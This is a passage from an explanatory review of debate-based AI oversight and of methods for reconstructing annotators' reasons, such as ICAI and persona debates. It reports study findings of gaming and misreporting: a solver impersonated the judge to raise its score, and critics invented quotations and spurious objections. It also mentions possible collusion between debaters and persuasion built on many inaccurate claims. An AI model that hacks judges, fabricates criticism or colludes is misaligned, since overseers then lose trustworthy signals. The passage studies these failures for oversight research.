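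Genuine quotations probably account for much of this. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was most accurate when given only the quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The more persuasive debaters also used more genuine quotations. Selection seems to have favoured informative debaters because the judge could easily tell real information from invention. If it couldn't, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct.

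### Training by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went on to train the debater itself, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the same kind of hidden story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had learned from people's verdicts in earlier experiments. After some practice in imitating existing debates, the debater trained like this:

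1. The model debates a copy of itself.
2. At each of one side's turns, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. The judge reads the finished debates. Its average confidence in that side becomes the speech's reward, r.
4. Training makes the model favour the speech with the higher reward.

The strength of the preference that training aims for is

σ( 7 × (r₁ − r₂) ),

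where σ is the function that converts a gap between scores into a probability in RLHF. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The right answer appears nowhere in the calculation.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before this stage. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. The debater's speeches also contained 96% more quoted words. A consultant trained in a similar way used 70% fewer quotations, although that drop was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repetition.

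The debater's success also carried over to another judge better than the consultant's did. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the same contests. The two judges' verdicts on which versions of the debater were strongest had a correlation of 0.98. For versions of the consultant, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned the quirks of the judge used in training.

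This is the clearest evidence that training to win can make debaters more informative, though the improvement seems to have come from better evidence rather than better replies. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the verdicts were combined, to 75% when the judge read both consultants side by side, and to 77% with debate. The judge did just as well with one-round debates, in which nobody could reply. In one sample debate about why a family is travelling, the two replies open with almost the same sentence, each accusing the other side of misinterpreting a character's words.

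### A critic that trains alongside the solver

When a story is hidden from the judge, a debater who can read it can always win by quoting more of it. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 maths experiment, nothing was hidden from the judge, and adding a critic still kept the judge reliable for longer. However, the arguments that the solver and the critic learned to write are less reassuring.

The judge assessed each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a score of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the version without a critic, the solver soon began to raise its score crudely, by inserting comments written as if by the judge or a critic. Kenton and colleagues found that by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

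Asking the judge to compare answers, as annotators usually do, didn't solve the problem. In a preliminary test without a critic, the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

With a critic, the solver stopped impersonating anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which is what an annotator would want, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A judge can learn almost nothing from the fact that such a critic objects, and so has to assess the objection itself.

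These results also depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's statements grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A word limit also has a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

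When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Allowing the solver to reply brought its accuracy nearly up to the level it reached with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference in preliminary tests. This supports the idea that replies can matter during training, but mainly when the judge can't detect false criticisms on its own. The solver's replies had problems too, including capital letters and accusations against the critic.

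Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. They suspect the problems were too easy for the model, which led the other researchers to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. Different models and problems could also explain the contrast. But in both experiments, the solver improved even though its critic was often misleading.

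Whether the critic needs to be honest depends on the purpose of the training. In Kenton and colleagues' plan, as in the original proposal, developers use only the opening answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, and they accept that it may lie if this makes the solver's answers more robust. This is a reasonable way to train a solver, but annotators who read the objections to find out what they missed need those objections to be true, and this training gives the critic no direct incentive to tell the truth.

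The obvious alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this, using known answers to determine which verdicts were right. The critic improved only slowly, though it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for that alone. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

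### Does the critic need training at all?

If a critic only has to be good enough to catch errors, developers could leave it untrained so that it doesn't learn to bluff. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, tested this in 2026 using best-of-N selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each question, its researchers collected 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. They could then vary how strongly they selected for solutions the judge accepted, or for critiques that led the judge to reject a solution.

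Suppose the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst for the solver) to N (best), and the procedure draws n of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best. The chance of ending up with the solution ranked k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ.

More draws increase the pressure to please the judge. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. With ten draws, the chance that the selected solution comes from the bottom half is only 0.1%.

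On programming problems, this pressure alone made the chosen solutions less accurate while the judge approved of them more. Adding a critique from an ordinary, unselected critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on programming problems, formal proofs or grid puzzles. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the results became noisier as selection became stronger, so Arcadia Alignment could not rule out a small benefit.

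Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in preliminary tests. When they used a fixed critic instead of one that trained alongside the solver, the results were similar to having no critic, or worse. Both findings could be right. A solver in a long training run can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to counter it. Selecting among 50 existing solutions can't produce a trick that none of them contains. If this explains the difference, an untrained critic may be enough to help annotators judge the answers of today's models, but not to train a new model against the annotators' verdicts for a long time.

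### How persuasive models already are

Models have become very persuasive without any debate training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

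The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

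Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), considers this good news for human reasonableness because it means persuasion requires facts. The findings on accuracy weaken his argument. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

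The study is closer to a test of consultants than of debaters, because its persuaders had no opponent and the questions were about policy. An opponent could challenge some false claims, but not 37 of them in one short reply, so the results are a good reason to keep turns short. They also fit Kenton and colleagues' experience with word limits. The persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI system shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this doesn't help with annotation, because annotators record their judgments straight away.

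### What else must hold

Developers who want to rely on debate training would need a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carro and colleagues cite one based on debate, which Buhl and others sketched in 2025. A high win rate could be only part of such a case, since Wen and colleagues' models also became better at winning approval.

Both debaters would have to be trying to win and be good at it. A stable win rate doesn't show this, because it can stay the same whether both debaters improve or neither does. Kenton and colleagues checked by playing earlier versions of each model against later ones. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%. They add that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and making sure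 training never rewards collusion.

The judge's mistakes would also have to be rare or harmless enough. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a learning problem and show that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns. They also find cases in which an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge. The first result doesn't show that large errors are usual, and Kenton and colleagues' solver improved even though its judge made many mistakes. But it means that developers can't assume that a judge who is right 95% of the time will produce a model that is right as often.

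Good behaviour in debates would then have to continue without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether training can correct a model that behaves badly at first. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and it initially obeyed, though it occasionally mentioned the instruction. Training overcame the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions. They did not test a habit of deception acquired in earlier training, which is much harder to override than an instruction in a prompt.

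Finally, the benefits would have to extend to questions without an answer key, which Kenton and colleagues call the most critical open question. In mathematics, they could see accuracy fall while the judge's approval rose. A developer training a chatbot to answer questions about shellfish allergies might see only the rising approval. Kenton and colleagues suggest checking results on such tasks with a stronger model kept out of the training. This would reveal errors the stronger model can recognise, but not considerations it also misses.

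## Can model debates recover the reasons behind annotators' choices?

An annotator's reasons for a choice, such as a past hospital stay because of a shellfish allergy, can't be checked against an answer key. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct such reasons after the annotator has chosen, by having models debate what might explain the choice.

### From choices to written principles

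The work builds on a method that Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), usually shortened to ICAI. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model follows it when judging answers. ICAI starts from judgments that people have already made and looks for a short constitution that would reproduce them:

1. A model sees two answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as preferring the politer answer.
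2. Software groups principles that are nearly identical.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The software drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus wrong ones, and the top few become the constitution.

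Suppose the rule "choose the more cautious reply" applies to 40 pairs out of 100 and matches the annotator's choice on 30 of them. Its net score is 20, the 30 matches minus the 10 mismatches. "Choose the longer reply" applies to 90 pairs and matches on 50, for a net score of 10. The caution rule ranks higher, although the length rule matches more choices. To test the finished constitution, a model reads it and predicts the annotators' choices, and the constitution is scored by the share of predictions that are correct.

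Findeis and colleagues first tried this on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often matched the rules closely. The researchers also reversed real annotators' choices, so that the data seemed to favour the worse answers. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed ones without a constitution, and 66% with one derived from 65 examples. The method can therefore pick up preferences that differ from the model's own.

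It also picks up patterns that few annotators would offer as reasons. In one dataset, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to. A preference for neutrality over information matched 58% of choices in PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, but only 41% in votes from Chatbot Arena. Developers can use these patterns to see what a model would learn from the data, whether or not annotators had them in mind. But Findeis and colleagues warn against claiming that a constitution reconstructs anyone's actual reasoning.

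### Adding a debate among personas

ICAI explains each choice in a single pass. Kingslin and colleagues argue that this misses much of the nuance when several criteria interact, as they do when someone chooses between two stories. In Democratic ICAI, models take on different personas and debate each comparison, which produces several competing rationales. The researchers derive principles from these rationales to guide two kinds of judge, a language model and a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a branching series of simple tests.

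The method was tested on MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two collections of preferences about creative work. Averaged across tasks, it predicted people's preferences better than other methods based on principles and better than prompting a model to deliberate. The comparison with prompting is more informative because it helps separate the effect of debate from the effect of thinking for longer. Language models acting as annotators also preferred the constitutions the debates produced.

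Better prediction matters because a principle that predicts new choices has captured something about them. The models' preference for the constitutions means less, because a list of principles can be clear and persuasive without describing the people whose choices it summarises.

The personas are also a source of error. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave debating models personas that varied in age, gender, political ideology, social class, nationality and personality, and found that these affected both the models' moral stances and the outcomes of their debates. Different personas could therefore produce different reasons for the same choice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that a model argues more persuasively for a position it would have chosen anyway. A persona may therefore lose a debate only because the model doesn't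 share its views, and its rationale may then carry less weight than it did with the annotator.

A persona can still produce a reason that nobody recorded. In the Pell Grant example, a model playing a low-income student might generate the argument that information about the grant could decide whether the student can afford college. But without data on the customers' incomes, the debate can't show which customers had that reason or how many did.

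### Telling a recovered reason from an invented one

Suppose an annotator always chooses the reply with more safety warnings, and in 90 pairs out of 100 that is also the longer reply. A constitution with the rule "choose the longer reply" would reproduce 90% of the annotator's choices but be wrong about the reason, and only the other ten pairs could reveal the mistake.

Real constitutions fit annotators' choices far less closely, so many rival explanations remain possible. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested ICAI with six models on three datasets. A model following the constitution reproduced 64.5% of the choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Constitutions with substantially different content could do about equally well.

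A list of principles also leaves open how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose the principles are to be cautious, brief and friendly, and a reply to the shellfish question is cautious but long and cold. The reply fails if each principle gets one vote, but passes if caution takes priority. Using the same constitution for both methods, Clifford and colleagues found that a language model's verdicts matched a simple majority vote among the principles only 73% of the time.

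The language model was more accurate than the vote (64.5% against 60.7%), but this may be because it used criteria of its own that weren't in the constitution. If so, part of its accuracy is not evidence about the annotators' reasons. When Clifford and colleagues rewrote vague principles and discarded weak ones, the gap in accuracy nearly closed and agreement rose to 78%.

Decision trees make every step visible, but they have trouble adding up many small considerations. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least

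2^((d−1)/2) endpoints

to reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly, for odd d. With 31 principles, that is 32,768. A tree small enough for a person to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles in a fixed order, even if the annotators were weighing many at once.

A principle's wording also doesn't determine which answer it favours. When two different models both thought a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which one it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself about 81% of the time.

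There are at least three ways to check whether a reason is genuine. The first is to plant known reasons in artificial data and see whether the method finds them, as Findeis and colleagues did. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) also used data with known principles, and concluded that ICAI lets weak, unrepresentative principles survive into its later steps, where they displace better ones. But a planted rule such as a preference for cats is much simpler than most human reasons, so finding it is only a minimum requirement.

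The second is to ask people. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) extends ICAI by building principles from the reasons annotators gave for their preferences, and people in a survey preferred the resulting constitution overall. But a stated reason may not have caused the choice, since most of Wu's participants didn't notice when they were justifying an answer they had rejected.

The third check, which seems the most convincing, is to edit the answers and ask the annotator to choose again. If an annotator chose the cautious shrimp reply because of its warning, removing the warning should change their choice, and shortening the rest of the reply should not. This would test the cause directly for each annotator and also catch people who misreport their own reasons. An annotator with no settled preference would probably fail the check whatever reason the models proposed.

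Kingslin and colleagues' main results are better prediction and constitutions that models prefer. Both could occur whether the method recovered annotators' actual reasons or invented reasons that happen to fit. The method is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses about why people chose as they did. These hypotheses are useful because an editing test needs one to start from.

### When people are divided

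Creative preferences often have no right answer, so a good account of the reasons should include those of people who chose differently. To test how models handle such questions, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, or whether a father who stopped to help a stranger caused his son's later injury. Where they had records of people's answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% had agreed.

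Five models took each of three roles:

- **Answering.** The model agreed, disagreed or said that the matter was debatable.
- **Judging.** The model read a case for each side, and either picked the better one or scored each separately. It could declare a tie.
- **Debating.** Two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The models were generally most neutral when answering, and took sides much more often when they compared two cases as judges. Debates also ended in fewer ties than the models' neutral answers would suggest on controversial questions, matters of taste, moral dilemmas and several other categories. There were exceptions, such as the smaller Llama model, which became more neutral about social norms after a debate. When judging, each model kept much the same stance whichever models were debating, so the judge's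 habits seemed to matter more than the arguments.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Neutrality is also an imperfect goal, because if people split 70 to 30, a tie misrepresents them too, though less badly than a unanimous verdict. On the questions where Radharapu and colleagues knew how people had split, the more decisive judges matched the split less well.

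The study's results are more encouraging for the arguments than for the verdicts. Models could argue well for either side, and judges who scored the sides separately often gave two well-argued cases the same mark. A debate can therefore record reasons on both sides of a question that divides people, but a verdict that only names a winner leaves out the losing side's reasons, so a developer who wants them should keep the transcript.

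### Why both debaters may leave out the same thing

A debate can't bring out a point that neither model has thought of. How much this matters depends on how often the two models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this overlap.

Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

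CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option an average probability of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, then

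expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70% of the questions, each is the only one right on another 10%, and both choose the same wrong option on the last 10%, they agree 80% of the time. Their CAPA is then (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 would mean that they were no more alike than independent models, and the maximum is 1.

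Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

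They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, and two of the best models are chosen as debaters, each will catch less of what the other misses than their separate abilities suggest.

A rough calculation shows how much shared omissions could weaken a debate. Suppose each debater overlooks a given consideration 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both will overlook it 4% of the time. If their omissions have a correlation of 0.5, both will overlook it 12% of the time. If they always overlook the same things, the figure is 20%, and the second debater adds nothing. Goel and colleagues studied wrong answers to exam questions, so extending their findings to omitted considerations is an inference, but it would be surprising if models shared wrong answers and not omissions.

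Most debate experiments use two copies of one model, which is close to the worst case. Giving the copies different personas changes what they emphasise but adds no knowledge. Pairing different models should help more, for the same reason that a panel of diverse judges can outperform a panel of identical ones.

### Asking the annotator instead

A model can also question the annotator. For *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) recruited 133 people and asked each to label an Amazon review that might be sarcastic and a sentence that might express a relation between a person and a place. For example, does a sentence saying that a man died at his home in London express that he lived there?

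Participants labelled the items and rated their confidence, then discussed each label with Claude 3 Haiku. The model was told to act like Socrates. It asked for evidence and other possible readings, and was supposed to stay neutral and avoid outside knowledge. Participants had to reply at least twice, and could then change their labels.

After discussing items with a model, annotators changed 24% of their labels on the relation task and 6% on the sarcasm task. Of 71 relation labels with a known right answer, 38 (54%) were right before the discussion and 46 (65%) afterwards. The study compares this with a 2018 experiment in which annotators discussed the same items with each other and accuracy went from 47% to 49%. But the experiments took place years apart with different participants, so the comparison can't show that a model is a better discussion partner than a person.

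The improvement may also overstate how well the method works. The right answer was "not expressed" for 45 of the 71 labels, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 63%. After the conversations, correct "not expressed" labels rose from 20 to 29, while correct "expressed" labels fell from 18 to 17. Khadar and colleagues report that in rare cases the model wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relation outright, which would have pushed them towards "not expressed". One participant complained that the model was insistent, and another that it was easy to "steam roll".

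Participants also became more confident: across both tasks, they were "very sure" of 58% of their labels before the conversations and 85% afterwards. The model often summarised a participant's argument and then approved it, which probably explains some of the increase.

The transcripts are more useful than the revised labels for finding reasons that annotators weren't asked to give. One participant called a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". In reply to a question from the model, the participant said that a plainer title, saying only that the reviewer hadn't liked the product, would have changed their mind. The question was a verbal form of the editing test, and the answer identifies the reason far more precisely than a label could. A developer could then check the answer by showing the participant the review with the plain title.

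Participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole study and received $5 for labelling two items. At that rate, the method would be affordable for a sample of difficult items but not for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Khadar and colleagues' model also concentrated on the wording of each item. Munir and colleagues' interviews asked people about their lives before they rated anything, and seem better suited to bringing out an experience such as a stay in hospital.

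An earlier experiment suggests how to check whether a text represents the people whose opinions it draws on. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to write down their opinions on questions that divided them, and had a model draft statements that a group could agree on. When the researchers silently left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements evidently depended on what each person had written. A similar test would work for Democratic ICAI. Annotators could compare principles derived from their own choices with principles derived from a stranger's, without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell the difference, the principles would probably be too generic to count as anyone's reasons.

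The methods would record quite different things about the choice between the two shrimp replies:

| Method | What people provide | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI | Choices | A preference for cautious replies | Why caution matters to this annotator |
| Democratic ICAI | Choices | Several possible grounds for caution, such as the risk to a child | Which of them the annotator had, if any |
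| Socratic questioning | Choices and answers to questions | The annotator's stay in hospital, if they mention it | Reasons they can't or won't put into words |
| Consensus statements | Written opinions | Advice that the whole group can accept | Objections that the wording smooths over |

A developer could combine these methods. Annotators should give their own reasons first, because people agree too readily with a plausible explanation that someone else supplies. Models could then debate to offer reasons the annotators hadn't mentioned, and the annotators could say which of these applied to them. For the choices that matter most, the developer could edit the answers to test whether those reasons affect what annotators choose.
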